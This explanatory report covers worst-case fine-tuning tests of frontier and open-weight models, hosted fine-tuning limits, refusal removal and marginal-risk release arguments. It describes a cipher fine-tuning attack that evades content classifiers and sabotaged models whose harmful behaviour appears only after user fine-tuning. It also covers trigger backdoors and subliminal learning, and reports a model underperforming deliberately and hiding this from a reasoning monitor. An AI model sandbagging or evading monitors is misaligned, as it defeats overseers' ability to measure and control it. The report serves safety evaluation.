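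A defence against fine-tuning may not stop simpler attacks. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* tested two defences against harmful fine-tuning by applying them to ordinary open-weight models, then attacking those models with changes that involve no training. The attacks' success rates rose to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model, the defence and the test.

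*TamperBench* covers more models and adds a systematic search for effective training settings. It applies nine attacks to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five models with built-in defences. For each combination of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 sets of training settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without reducing the model's score on a general exam by more than 10%. Without that limit, the search selected a version of Qwen3-8B whose exam score had fallen from 59% to 18%. The researchers rated harmfulness from 0 to 1, according to whether the answers were compliant, specific and convincing. Every model reached at least 0.74 under the attack that made it most harmful.

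The most effective attack, whose training data borrows ideas from jailbreak prompts, scored highest on 14 of the 21 models. An evaluator who used only that attack would have underestimated the worst case on the other seven, though perhaps not by much, since its average score was 0.84 and ordinary full fine-tuning averaged 0.82. The study measures willingness to give harmful answers, so its results don't show how well a search would find the highest score on an expert biology test.

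### Why defences fail sooner in independent tests

Defences reportedly survive thousands of fine-tuning steps, but several hundred break them in independent tests. This gap has several causes. Besides stopping their tests too early, developers often test against the weak attack they had in mind when they built the defence.

*TamperBench* reproduced this problem by tuning the settings of a defence called Booster against an attack of at most 64 steps in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. On Qwen3-8B, tuning lowered the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. When the tuned defences were attacked at full strength, harmfulness reached at least 0.82 in every case.

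Small details of an attack can also change the result. *A Few Steps Further* describes an earlier study of two defences, TAR and RepNoise, in which researchers repeated the attacks with different random seeds, training software, learning-rate schedules, prompt formats or data. These changes overturned the original conclusions. An evaluator who runs one configuration and sees no effect may have chosen one that fails when others would work.

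Part of the gap may come from mixed units. *TamperBench* gives both figures in steps, citing Casper and colleagues, but their paper compares thousands or tens of thousands of training *examples* in developers' reports with several hundred *steps* in independent tests. At 32 examples per step, 10,000 examples take 313 steps, so the two figures could describe similar amounts of training. O'Brien and colleagues found earlier attacks hard to compare because the models, data, batch sizes and settings all varied. They also note that published step counts cover the full run, which can be much longer than the attack needed to succeed.

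The defences still fail under strong attacks, however the steps are counted. A low score on a defended model is weak evidence until someone with no stake in the defence has tried to break it.

### Random seeds and lucky scores

The tested maximum is the best of many noisy scores, so it is partly luck, as with the saved versions in the cybersecurity example. Suppose 25 versions would each get 48% right in the long run, and their errors are independent. On a test of 100 questions, the best of them will score about 58% on average. In practice, all the versions answer the same questions, so their errors are correlated and the bias is smaller.

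This bias overstates risk when a model is judged against an absolute threshold, but in a marginal comparison it can make a release look safer than it is. If an evaluator makes 100 attempts on an existing model and 25 on the new one, the existing model gets more chances at a lucky score. With independent errors, the extra attempts alone would raise the existing model's best score by nearly 3 points more than the new model's.

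Luck can inflate a recovery rate too. In the planted-ability example, if the recovered score of 52 was the best of 25 noisy results, a fresh test of the same version might give 42. The recovery rate would then fall from 85% to 67%. With the same 28-point gain on the real model, the lower rate raises the possible true maximum from 53 to about 62, which is above the danger threshold. The evaluator should therefore choose the best few versions with one set of questions and score them with another, for both the planted ability and the real one.

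Some studies take the maximum separately for each question. In its main results, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* counts an attack as successful on a prompt if any of up to 96 settings produces a harmful answer. Against one defence on one test, this measure gave a success rate of 93%. The single setting that had looked best on other prompts succeeded only 8% of the time, while the best five together reached 90%. The true maximum S∗(b) is for a single adaptation, so a score pooled across many can exceed it. The pooled score still matters if an attacker can keep several versions and recognise a good answer. The evaluator should state which kind of score the claim uses.

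A random seed determines chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples, so two seeds can produce models that really differ in ability. An attacker can train many times and keep the best result, so the evaluator should not average out all the differences between runs.

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 6 points across seeds and 5 points across repeated tests of a single model. The trained models' true scores then have a standard deviation of √(6² − 5²), or about 3.3 points. An attacker who did 50 training runs and could tell which had worked best would end up with a model about 7 points above the average. If the evaluator reports only an average over seeds, the margin has to cover those 7 points.

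Greenblatt and colleagues used three seeds, which is enough for a rough average but not for finding rare successes. If an attack works with one seed in five, three runs will miss it about half the time and ten runs about 11% of the time. Searches for good training settings can also miss rare successes. Forty random trials have an 87% chance of including one of the best 5% of settings, but only a 33% chance of including one of the best 1%. Software that uses earlier results to choose the next trial, as in *TamperBench*, should do better. The evaluator can plot the best score so far against the number of trials, and continue the search if the score is still rising at the end.

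### METR's review of gpt-oss

A developer that tests its own model has a reason to stop searching once the result looks acceptable, so outside scrutiny is useful even if the developer's staff are careful. OpenAI shared its fine-tuning method for gpt-oss with METR and other outside reviewers, and METR later published an account of its part in the review.

OpenAI limited METR's review to its own experiments in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. METR could recommend better elicitation or additional tests if they were relevant to catastrophic risk and OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights.

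METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve its account before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but OpenAI did ask it to remove a reference to differences between an early draft of the fine-tuning study and the published version, because OpenAI considers such drafts confidential.

The reviewers started with that early draft, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests on a fine-tuned version of o4-mini, on which the researchers had first tried the method. They then met the researchers to ask questions. METR made 17 recommendations, of which 7 concerned elicitation, 6 additional tests and 1 a safeguard, while 3 asked for information. It marked six as highly urgent:

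| Urgent recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Run extra checks on ProtocolQA, the test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | Corrected the test and reran it on all the models |
| Train on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added protocols in which o3 had planted mistakes |
| Show how biology and cybersecurity scores change with more computation per answer | Published this for one test |
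| State what compute, expertise and data the assumed attackers have | Described its threat model in the study |
| Report how often the model refuses before and after fine-tuning, and separate refusals from lack of ability | Published results for a version with refusals removed, and described how it removed them |
| Give clear criteria for classing a model as High, and justify them and the use of ProtocolQA | Explained why it used ProtocolQA, but did not publish its thresholds |

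OpenAI counts nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR counts eight as implemented. The difference is probably the urgent recommendation on the criteria for High, which METR describes as partly addressed. METR lists the other five urgent recommendations as implemented. Its count is fairly generous, because it includes the request about computation even though OpenAI published results for only one test. OpenAI acted on five of the seven elicitation recommendations but only two of the six for additional tests.

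METR's review made OpenAI's attack stronger, most clearly through the new training data on laboratory protocols. METR examined OpenAI's search but did not run its own, so the review does not measure how much stronger the attack could still have been.

A second team with access to the weights could help the evaluator estimate how many improvements to the attack the search has missed. Besides comparing the two teams' best scores, the evaluator can compare the improvements each team found. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of them turn up in a later catch. If one team finds eight changes to the attack that raise the score, the other finds six, and four are on both lists, the estimated total is 8 × 6 / 4 = 12. The teams have found ten between them, so about two remain. Teams that have read the same papers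 will tend to find the same changes, which makes this estimate too low. The second team should therefore have a different background from the first and should not see its results until both have finished.

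## Whether the bound holds when the developer hosts the fine-tuning

Some developers keep a model's weights private but let customers fine-tune it on the developer's own servers. A bound is easier to defend here than for a downloadable model, because the developer, as the host, sets much of the adversary budget instead of guessing it. The argument runs as follows:

1. The host fixes the training methods, the rank, the number of steps and the amount of data, so every customer's adaptation belongs to a known set, A_h.
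2. The base model and the adapters stay on the host's servers, so nobody can train them further elsewhere.
3. The evaluator can search A_h with better tools than any customer has, including the weights themselves and more computing.
4. The tested maximum plus a margin therefore covers every customer: max s(M + a) ≤ S′ + m, taken over all a in A_h.

If the developer limits customers to 50 million training tokens, the evaluator can test at that limit and doesn't have to extrapolate. At the speed and price assumed earlier, supervised training on 50 million tokens costs about $26 for a model with 41 billion active weights, so $10,000 would pay for almost 400 attempts. The evaluator still needs a margin in case customers have better data or settings, but doesn't need one for additional compute.

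### Repeated jobs and extra accounts

Limits on tokens and steps, like a limit on rank, do little if customers can start each job from the result of the last one. For example, eight jobs of 50 million tokens add up to 400 million. The host therefore has to total the tokens, steps and rank of every job since the original base model, and the evaluator has to test at those totals.

A new account starts again from the base model, so opening one doesn't get around these totals unless the service lets accounts share or merge adapters. But it gives an attacker more tries. Suppose the true abilities of the trained versions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3.3 points, the figure from the earlier example of random seeds. The best of an evaluator's 25 runs would be about 6.5 points above the average, and the best of 1,000 runs spread over many accounts would be about 10.7 points above.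 If the attacker could recognise the best version, the margin would have to be about 4 points larger.

Attackers can also use the answers of a model adapted in one account to train a model in another. Each adapter stays within the limits, but the second benefits from both rounds of training, so the evaluator should include at least one attack of this kind. If the attacker instead trains an open model on the answers, the result is not a derivative of the hosted model and the bound doesn't cover it.

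### Customers' own data

The host can limit how much data customers upload, but some customers will have better data than the evaluator. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of whether the new flagship model could help experts create novel biological threats. The test used unpublished measurements from academic researchers and from a company that runs laboratory tests for drug discovery. Organisations with such data could also be customers.

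In another of these tests, the model receives 5,000 labelled sequences and predicts how well variants of a virus used in gene therapy will assemble. Astra scored 0.528, below the provisional danger threshold of 0.600. A gene-therapy company might have many more measurements, and fine-tuning on them might raise the score to the threshold. The published score does not show whether it would, because the evaluator did not have the company's data.

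A host holds both the customer's data and the finished adapter, so it can run the dangerous-capability tests on the adapted model before the customer uses it. This is not possible once the weights are public. Testing every job would be expensive, but the host could test the few that use specialised biological or security data. If its contracts forbid such tests, the safety claim should exclude those jobs.

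### Stolen weights

A thief who takes the base model's weights can ignore every limit on the service, so the host should treat theft as a separate way for the claim to fail. If there is a 5% chance that the margin is too small and a 2% chance that someone steals the weights before the claim expires, the chance of at least one happening is no more than 7%. OpenAI encrypts saved copies of Astra and restricts access to them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also lists controls against weight theft among the protections. These measures make theft less likely, but a host can leave theft out of the total only if it shows that the chance of theft is negligible.

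A stolen adapter is useless without its base model. But some hosts may offer fine-tuning on models whose weights are already public, and anyone who obtains a leaked adapter for one of those models can use it outside the host's service.

### What a helpful-only test covers

OpenAI and Anthropic both test helpful-only versions of their models for some dangers, which takes much less work than imitating customers' fine-tuning. But a helpful-only model is just one of the adaptations an evaluator would test in a full search. Its score covers a customer who only removes refusals, provided that the helpful-only version complies with requests and is as capable as the released model.

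Neither condition holds automatically. Anthropic's helpful-only model occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of dual-use or harmful biology tasks, though Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions. When OpenAI tested how well models predict the effects of mutations on a human protein, the helpful-only version of Astra scored 0.35 and Astra itself scored 0.40. On predicting which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells, the helpful-only version scored 0.45 and Astra 0.42. All four scores were below the tests' provisional thresholds of 0.60 and 0.75. An evaluator should test both versions and use the higher score, as OpenAI did in its table for the protein test.

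A helpful-only test also relies on the model trying. Astra's accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 84.8% to 68.9% when OpenAI told it to underperform. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning flagged less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. These results show that Astra can underperform on request, not that it does so unprompted. But because a model can underperform deliberately, a low score from a helpful-only model needs some support from fine-tuning on the task.

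The larger problem is that fine-tuning can add capabilities. A helpful-only model has learned nothing new, so testing it does not measure what a customer could teach it. For gpt-oss, biology training added less than 5 points on each test, so a helpful-only test with tools and a modest margin would have nearly matched OpenAI's own search. But the open models that Kaunismaa and colleagues trained had no refusals left, and they still gained a lot from training on a stronger model's answers. A helpful-only test could fall even further short if the developer filtered dangerous material out of the original training data. The helpful-only version would score poorly, but a customer who had the missing material could train the model on it.

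### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google report

OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology. Four of the tests behind this judgment used a version that refuses some questions, so OpenAI reports each score twice, counting refusals first as failures and then as successes. The third column below is calculated from those two scores, assuming that refusals earned no marks. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Refusals count as failures | Refusals left out | Refusals count as successes | Expert threshold |
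|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8 | 60.2 | 63.1 | 31 |
| ProtocolQA | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.4 | 54 |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3 | 86.4 | 90.0 | 80 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4 | 57.0 | 63.5 | 36.4 |

On tacit knowledge, whether the model passes the expert threshold depends on how refusals are counted. OpenAI calls the score with refusals counted as successes a "conservative upper bound on performance". It is an upper bound for someone who only removes the refusals, but further training could exceed it. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI acknowledges that "evaluations represent a lower bound on potential capabilities" and that additional fine-tuning could bring out more. For the higher Critical level in biology, OpenAI reports results from helpful-only versions in areas where it has trained its models to refuse.

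Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns helping people with basic technical training make known weapons, and CB-2 concerns replacing the rare specialists needed to develop new ones. For expert red teaming and several CB-1 scores, Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only snapshot of the model, because refusals would have lowered the results. It ran the automated CB-2 tests on the final version. An earlier summary in the card says all these evaluations used the final version, which contradicts the detailed account. The model often gave the expert testers overconfident plans and guessed figures, and Anthropic suspects that the helpful-only version may be more prone to these faults. If so, the red teaming may have understated what a customer could get from the final version with its refusals carefully removed.

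Both companies describe attackers by their expertise. OpenAI's High level refers to novices and its Critical level partly to experts, while Anthropic's CB-1 gives undergraduate science degrees as an example and CB-2 refers to a "well-resourced team". These definitions describe the people who would use the model to make a weapon. A bound on customers' adapters also needs an assumption about how much compute and data someone could use to change the model, which these definitions do not include.

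Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic commits to "regularly evaluate our models against catastrophic risk thresholds and publish our findings". That sentence leaves open whether a version fine-tuned by a customer counts as one of Anthropic's models. There is a good argument that it should if Anthropic trains it and runs it on its own servers.

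Google's public descriptions of its process are more general. Google DeepMind (2025) says its holistic risk assessments include "comprehensive analyses of model capabilities", which could cover fine-tuned versions, but it doesn't specifically commit to testing them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists the main dangers the framework covers as weapons information, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation, with an exploratory approach to misalignment. Fortune reported that Google planned to release a fuller safety report "once per model family". One expert worried that Google might stop publishing separate results for versions it had fine-tuned itself for work such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the base model.

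### Models that are already over the threshold

Developers of some current models cannot argue that the models are safe because their abilities are limited. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity, and Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities. At those levels, the condition S′ + m < T fails before any customer fine-tunes the model. The developers instead depend on refusals, restricted access, and classifiers that screen prompts and responses. A bound can still help with a higher threshold that the model has not reached, such as CB-2. For the threshold it has already reached, the helpful-only score shows roughly what a customer would gain by removing the refusals.

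Fine-tuning can also help an attacker avoid the screening. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes an attack that teaches a model to read and write in a cipher. The altered model looks fairly safe when asked harmful questions in ordinary English, but it answers the same questions in the cipher when they are asked that way. A classifier that understands only plain language could miss both the request and the reply. A helpful-only test measures ability in ordinary language, so it does not test for this weakness in the service's screening.

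A host may therefore make its claim conditional on rejecting harmful jobs, but it needs to know how many get through. Egler and colleagues ran eight kinds of attack through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and all of them evaded the existing checks. They then had a language model inspect each job's data and question the job's model before and after training. This audit caught 56.2% of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%, though that rate is based on one false alarm in 100 audits of only five harmless fine-tunes. If each job had an independent 56.2% chance of detection, an attacker who submitted three jobs would get at least one past the audit 82% of the time.

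### Safety lost by accident

An evaluator who looks for the most dangerous adapter removes the refusals deliberately. This reveals nothing about how often ordinary customers remove them by mistake. The worst-case test estimates a maximum, S∗, but accidental harm depends on an average:

H = Σ p(a) · h(M + a)

Here p(a) is the share of customers who make adapter a, and h is how often the adapted model misbehaves in ordinary use. A model with no useful knowledge of weapons can have a low S∗ but a high H, for example if many companies' customer-service versions start giving reckless medical advice.

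Qi and colleagues had already shown that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, and later experiments show how much the effect varies. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch Your Steps*, trained two small Llama models for 2,000 steps on four ordinary datasets. They also made a sabotaged copy of each model and trained it in the same way. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests on which the models gave answers that broke content policies:

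| Model | Before fine-tuning | After general instructions | After code | After mathematics | After medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, 1 billion weights | 13.9 | 10.6 | 32.6 | 19.8 | 8.8 |
| Sabotaged, 1 billion weights | 14.2 | 51.5 | 82.8 | 93.0 | 73.6 |
| Clean, 3 billion weights | 4.4 | 11.0 | 42.7 | 24.2 | 22.5 |
| Sabotaged, 3 billion weights | 3.1 | 55.5 | 89.9 | 94.7 | 92.1 |

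Fine-tuning on harmless programming examples made the larger clean model almost ten times as likely to give a harmful answer. But two of the four datasets slightly lowered the smaller model's rate of harmful answers, so a host cannot assume that all fine-tuning is equally damaging.

Some narrow training damages a model's behaviour well outside the subject of the training data, an effect called emergent misalignment. Egler and colleagues summarise two 2025 studies (Betley et al.; Wang et al.) in which models trained on insecure code or bad advice took on a generally malicious persona. The apparent purpose of the data seems to matter, because training on insecure code presented as educational material did not have this effect. A software company that fine-tuned a model on its archive of badly written code could plausibly cause the problem by accident.

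The study by Betley and colleagues also includes a version that is harder to notice, in which the bad behaviour appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Another 2025 study describes subliminal learning, in which a model picks up misalignment from innocent-looking number sequences written by a misaligned model. This may require the two models to have the same architecture, so Egler and colleagues consider it a less likely attack on a fine-tuning service. Still, a host that only reads the training data would miss subliminal learning, and one that only asks the adapted model a standard list of harmful questions would miss behaviour that needs a trigger.

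### Behaviour that appears only after fine-tuning

The sabotaged models in the table passed the same safety test as the clean ones until someone fine-tuned them. Gloaguen and colleagues had trained them to minimise a sum of three terms:

λ₁ · KL(θ, θ_r) + λ₂ · L(ft(θ)) + λ₃ · L(θ + ε)

The first term keeps the model's weights θ close in behaviour to a well-behaved reference model, θ_r. The second rewards misbehaviour that appears only after fine-tuning, since L is low when the model misbehaves and ft(θ) is the model after 50 simulated steps of a user's fine-tuning. The third does the same for random changes ε to the weights, which makes the effect less dependent on how the user trains. The λs set how much each term counts. The saboteur doesn't need to know what data the user will choose.

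After training on medical questions, the smaller sabotaged model gave harmful answers 73.6% of the time, compared with 8.8% for the clean model. That ratio of just over eight is the largest in the table between a sabotaged and a clean model trained on the same data. The method could also plant harmless-looking faults. In a separate experiment, fine-tuned models inserted a brand name into up to 65.3% of their answers. A customer who checked only whether the model had improved at medicine or mathematics might not notice either problem.

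Hosts have some protection because the attacker must supply the base model. A host that offers fine-tuning on other publishers' models is therefore more exposed than one that trained its own. Gloaguen and colleagues also tested only models with up to 3 billion weights, and the attack was much weaker with LoRA. In the brand-name experiment, full fine-tuning on three datasets activated the behaviour in 43.6%, 12.7% and 26.1% of answers, while LoRA activated it in 8.8%, 0.2% and 3.6%. These figures hardly support Gloaguen and colleagues' description of the attack as robust to LoRA.

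A worst-case search would probably miss this kind of sabotage, because an evaluator who has deliberately removed the refusals has no reason to test whether harmless data would have removed them too. The host can check for it by fine-tuning a new base model on several harmless datasets and repeating the safety tests. This takes little compute, since the planted behaviour appeared after a few hundred steps. Adding random noise to the weights can also reveal the behaviour without any training.

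### Sampling ordinary jobs

To estimate H, the host has to test adapters like the ones its customers make. It could draw a random sample of real jobs, with the customers' permission, or build similar ones from public data. For each job, it would compare how the model responds before and after training to harmful requests, to unrelated questions that might reveal emergent misalignment, and to harmless requests that the model should not refuse. It should run these tests with its customers' standing instructions, since these also affect how the model behaves.

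The sample has to include enough of each common type of job. In the larger clean Llama model, training on code left a harmful-answer rate nearly four times as high as training on general instructions did, so an average over all jobs could hide a serious problem in models trained on code. The sample also has to be large enough to detect rare failures. If the host tests 300 randomly chosen jobs and finds no serious loss of safety, the true share of affected jobs could still be about 1% at the 95% confidence level, or 200 of 20,000 customer models. A sample of 300 would miss a failure that affects one job in 1,000 about 74% of the time.

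Hosts can also use this kind of testing to check whether a defence works. Some may want to mix safety examples into customers' training data, which Egler and colleagues mention as a defence. They could run the same sampled jobs with and without the extra examples, and check that the customers' models still do their intended work.

### When to test again

The bound depends on the service as the evaluator tested it, and hosts change their services often. New base models are the most obvious reason to repeat the test. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 was far from able to run an influence campaign on its own. In September, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called that result inconclusive because the test appears too easy and uses simulated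 people. Even so, a host could not have relied on the July result for the September model.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has extra safeguards for general users, some of which are relaxed in Mythos for vetted customers. Moving a customer from one to the other would change what that customer could do with an adapter without changing the weights.

| Change to the service | What the host should test again |
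|---|---|
| A new or updated base model | The worst-case search and the sample of ordinary jobs |
| More data, steps or successive jobs, or a higher total rank | The worst-case search at the new limits |
| A new training method, such as reinforcement learning with rewards that customers write | The worst-case search with that method, and a sample of jobs that use it |
| Permission to share, merge or download adapters | Attacks that combine adapters or continue training them outside the service |
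| New tools, such as web browsing, or many more attempts per question | The most dangerous adapted versions found so far, with the new tools |
| Weaker classifiers or job screening, or exemptions for more customers | Every part of the claim that depended on those safeguards |
| A new group of customers with specialised data | Training on similar data, and a sample of their jobs |
| A stronger model that customers can use to write training data | The attacks that train on another model's answers |

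If the weights are stolen, retesting the service is not enough, because the limits in the first premise do not apply to the thief. For the other changes, the host can delay the new feature until the tests are complete. If a test fails after the feature is in use, the host can restore the old limits and switch off the adapters that customers made under the new limits.

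## Whether the bound holds when the weights are public

A developer that has published a model's weights cannot switch off a dangerous adapter the way a host can, because downloaded copies keep working even if the developer deletes the original file. Casper and colleagues report that people download the larger gpt-oss model more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models.

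The case for a bound on a hosted model depended on the host setting limits and keeping the weights on its servers. Once the weights are public, neither condition holds, so the adversary budget is only an estimate of what strangers will spend, and nobody can enforce it. The evaluator still has the advantage of searching first, but that advantage shrinks as computing gets cheaper and other people publish better methods, new data and stronger models to learn from.

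Attackers can also keep trying for years, though repeating the same attack would help them less than better methods would. In the earlier example, the best of an evaluator's 25 runs was about 6.5 points above the average by chance. The best of 10,000 runs by outsiders would be about 12.7 points above it, and another 90,000 runs would add less than 2 points. Better methods and data raise the average itself, and evaluators cannot learn by how much from repeating today's attack.

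A claim about an open model can also be wrong without anyone noticing. A group that had trained a model to help with weapons would have little reason to upload it, so the absence of known dangerous derivatives is weak evidence that none exist.

### A claim with a date and a claim without one

A developer can support a claim that, by a given date, nobody working within budget b will have made a derivative that scores T or more. The evidence is the tested maximum, the margin, and an allowance for progress until that date.

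No test can support the claim that no derivative will ever score T. Someone with unlimited compute and data could use full fine-tuning to overwrite everything the model learned, so the possible derivatives include every model that anyone could ever build with the same architecture. The highest score among them depends on future AI research and hardly at all on the released model.

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes that evaluators describe each adversary by six attributes before testing: technical sophistication, knowledge of the dangerous field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon. The time horizon is how long the adversary will keep working, not the date when the claim expires. If an adversary plans a two-year project, a nine-month claim covers only what they finish in the first nine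 months.

Zhang also cites David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. This is a decisive objection to the undated claim, but the dated claim needs only good reasons to believe that certain people will not reach a certain score by a certain date. It may still turn out to be wrong.

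### How quickly altered versions appear

In May 2026, the Financial Times worked with Alice, an AI security company, to investigate altered open models. The newspaper used a publicly available tool to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware, according to its article, which The Irish Times republished as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The tool's creator said people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release the previous year, and that users had downloaded these models 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

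These are the creator's own figures, and downloads are not the same as users, since one person or automated system can download a model many times. But other counts also show rapid growth in "abliteration", the tool's method of removing refusals by editing the weights. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models at the end of May, compared with about 600 in 2024. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* later found more than 8,000 results for the term on the site. Some of these may be the same model in different formats.

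None of this contradicts a bound from adversarial fine-tuning, because an evaluator who removed the refusals has already tested such a model. The Financial Times and Alice showed that altered models answered questions about biological weapons and malware, but the article does not report how accurate or useful the answers were to an expert. The investigation does show that refusals give only brief protection, which lasted 90 minutes for Gemma 4 if the creator's account is correct.

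The public derivatives are also weak evidence of the most an adapted version could do. Most of those counted were made with a cheap method that removes refusals but teaches the model nothing. An evaluator who tested all 8,000 might learn less about the worst case than from one well-funded attempt to add biology knowledge.

### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling on 15 July 2026 and a smaller model, Inkling-Small, on 30 July. The company explains in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that neither model was among the most capable available, so it mainly asked whether releasing them would add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. It ran safety tests, gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling, and fine-tuned both models adversarially. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

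The company describes the fine-tuning as a study "to elicit worst-case capabilities", but its account covers only refusal removal. It trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then ran them on its tests of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber capabilities. The public account leaves out most of what a reader would need to judge the search:

| | What Thinking Machines published | What it did not publish |
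|---|---|---|
| Method | It fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests | The type of training, the data, the settings and the number of versions |
| Added ability | Nothing | Whether any version also had training in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity |
| Budget | Nothing | The compute, money, time and expertise it used or assumed an attacker would have |
| Tests | The subjects, and that some tasks used realistic settings | The names of the tests, and whether the altered models could browse the web |
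| Results | The altered models gave no new help and were comparable to existing open models | The scores, their uncertainty, and whether the models used for comparison still had their refusals |

The model cards have no scores for these dangers either, but Thinking Machines Lab reports that Inkling scored 98.6% on StrongREJECT and 78.0% on the adversarial part of FORTRESS, two tests of how a model handles harmful prompts. Both scores are for the released model, so they measure the behaviour that the company's own fine-tuning removed.

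The conclusion is still plausible. On the GPQA Diamond science questions, Inkling scored 87.2%, while the open models Kimi K2.6, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored between 88.8% and 91.1%. All three also did better than Inkling on a test of command-line work. If dangerous ability roughly follows general ability, Inkling was probably not the most dangerous open model. But a benchmark comparison could have shown that without any fine-tuning, and it would not show what abilities someone could add to the model.

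Of the four outside testers, only FAR.AI examined chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber dangers. Scale AI tested general misuse, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines reports that none found capabilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that posed by existing open models. The company does not say whether FAR.AI fine-tuned Inkling or received the altered versions, so the four reviews may not have tested the bound.

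Inkling-Small shows how quickly the hardware needed to run a capable model can shrink. A compressed version of Inkling needs four of Nvidia's B300 chips, but Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) lists a minimum of one for the smaller model, which came out 15 days later. Inkling-Small scored slightly higher than Inkling on GPQA Diamond and on a test of software repairs. But it scored only 20.6% on a test of factual recall, against Inkling's 43.9%, so it may be a worse starting point for work that depends on specialist knowledge. The company says it considered whether accessibility could make harmful abilities easier to use, but it does not explain how it weighed this.

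### What other open developers report

Casper and colleagues stated that OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model with reported adversarial fine-tuning, but Thinking Machines has since reported some for Inkling. OpenAI published its scores, a description of its training data and the adversary it assumed, while Thinking Machines published only one paragraph.

Casper and colleagues surveyed technical reports from the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads among those that released foundation models between January and October 2025, looking at each organisation's most popular model. Six of the ten reports mentioned choosing or filtering training data for safety. Only OpenAI's mentioned testing altered versions. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages, or tracing its derivatives. Reports on image and video models commonly used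 for deepfakes did not mention testing altered versions or any of these three measures. Casper and colleagues caution that developers may have done work they did not report.

More recently, Google told the Financial Times that its open models undergo "rigorous internal safety evaluations" before launch. A person close to Meta told the newspaper that the company assesses its open models' capabilities before release. As The Irish Times reports them, neither statement mentions fine-tuned versions, so it is unclear whether these evaluations cover them.

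In its framework with Concordia AI, Z.AI calls worst-case fine-tuning tests a necessary step, but the report on its GLM-4.5 model was one of the nine in the survey that did not mention any. For the later GLM-5.3, Tse and colleagues write that Z.AI published the weights only after completing safety evaluations, but they do not specify whether these included fine-tuning.

### Small steps past a dangerous level

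Thinking Machines argued that Inkling added little because people could already download models that were at least as strong. The main objection to such arguments is that a series of small increases can add up to a large one. In this invented example, each new open model scores four points higher than the last after adversarial fine-tuning. The danger threshold is 60, the margin is 6, and developers accept an increase of up to 10 points with the margin included:

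| Release | Best existing model | New model | New model plus margin | Increase, including margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45 | 49 | 55 | 10 |
| Second | 49 | 53 | 59 | 10 |
| Third | 53 | 57 | 63 | 10 |
| Fourth | 57 | 61 | 67 | 10 |
| Fifth | 61 | 65 | 71 | 10 |

All five releases pass. The fourth model exceeds the danger threshold, and the fifth scores 20 points higher than the best model available at the start. Five different companies could have made these releases, and each could have tested carefully and reported honestly.

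Several papers on risk policy warn of this effect. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that comparing each open release with the last is a "slippery slope" that could lead to exponential growth in risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that total risk could rise unnoticed as the baseline shifts.

A single careless developer can have the same effect as several careful ones. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* discusses companies that weaken their safeguards because rivals have, and notes that one defector could lead many others to defect at once. In the example, if someone released a model without testing it and it scored 65, every later model that scored up to 69 would pass. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls one relative release test a "moving target" and reports that DeepSeek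 and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations.

The argument for marginal risk is still correct about any one release. Once a model that scores 53 is public, holding back one that scores 57 prevents only a four-point increase. But each decision also affects later ones, because publishing the third model allows the fourth to pass. A developer who counts only the immediate increase leaves out the risk from those later releases.

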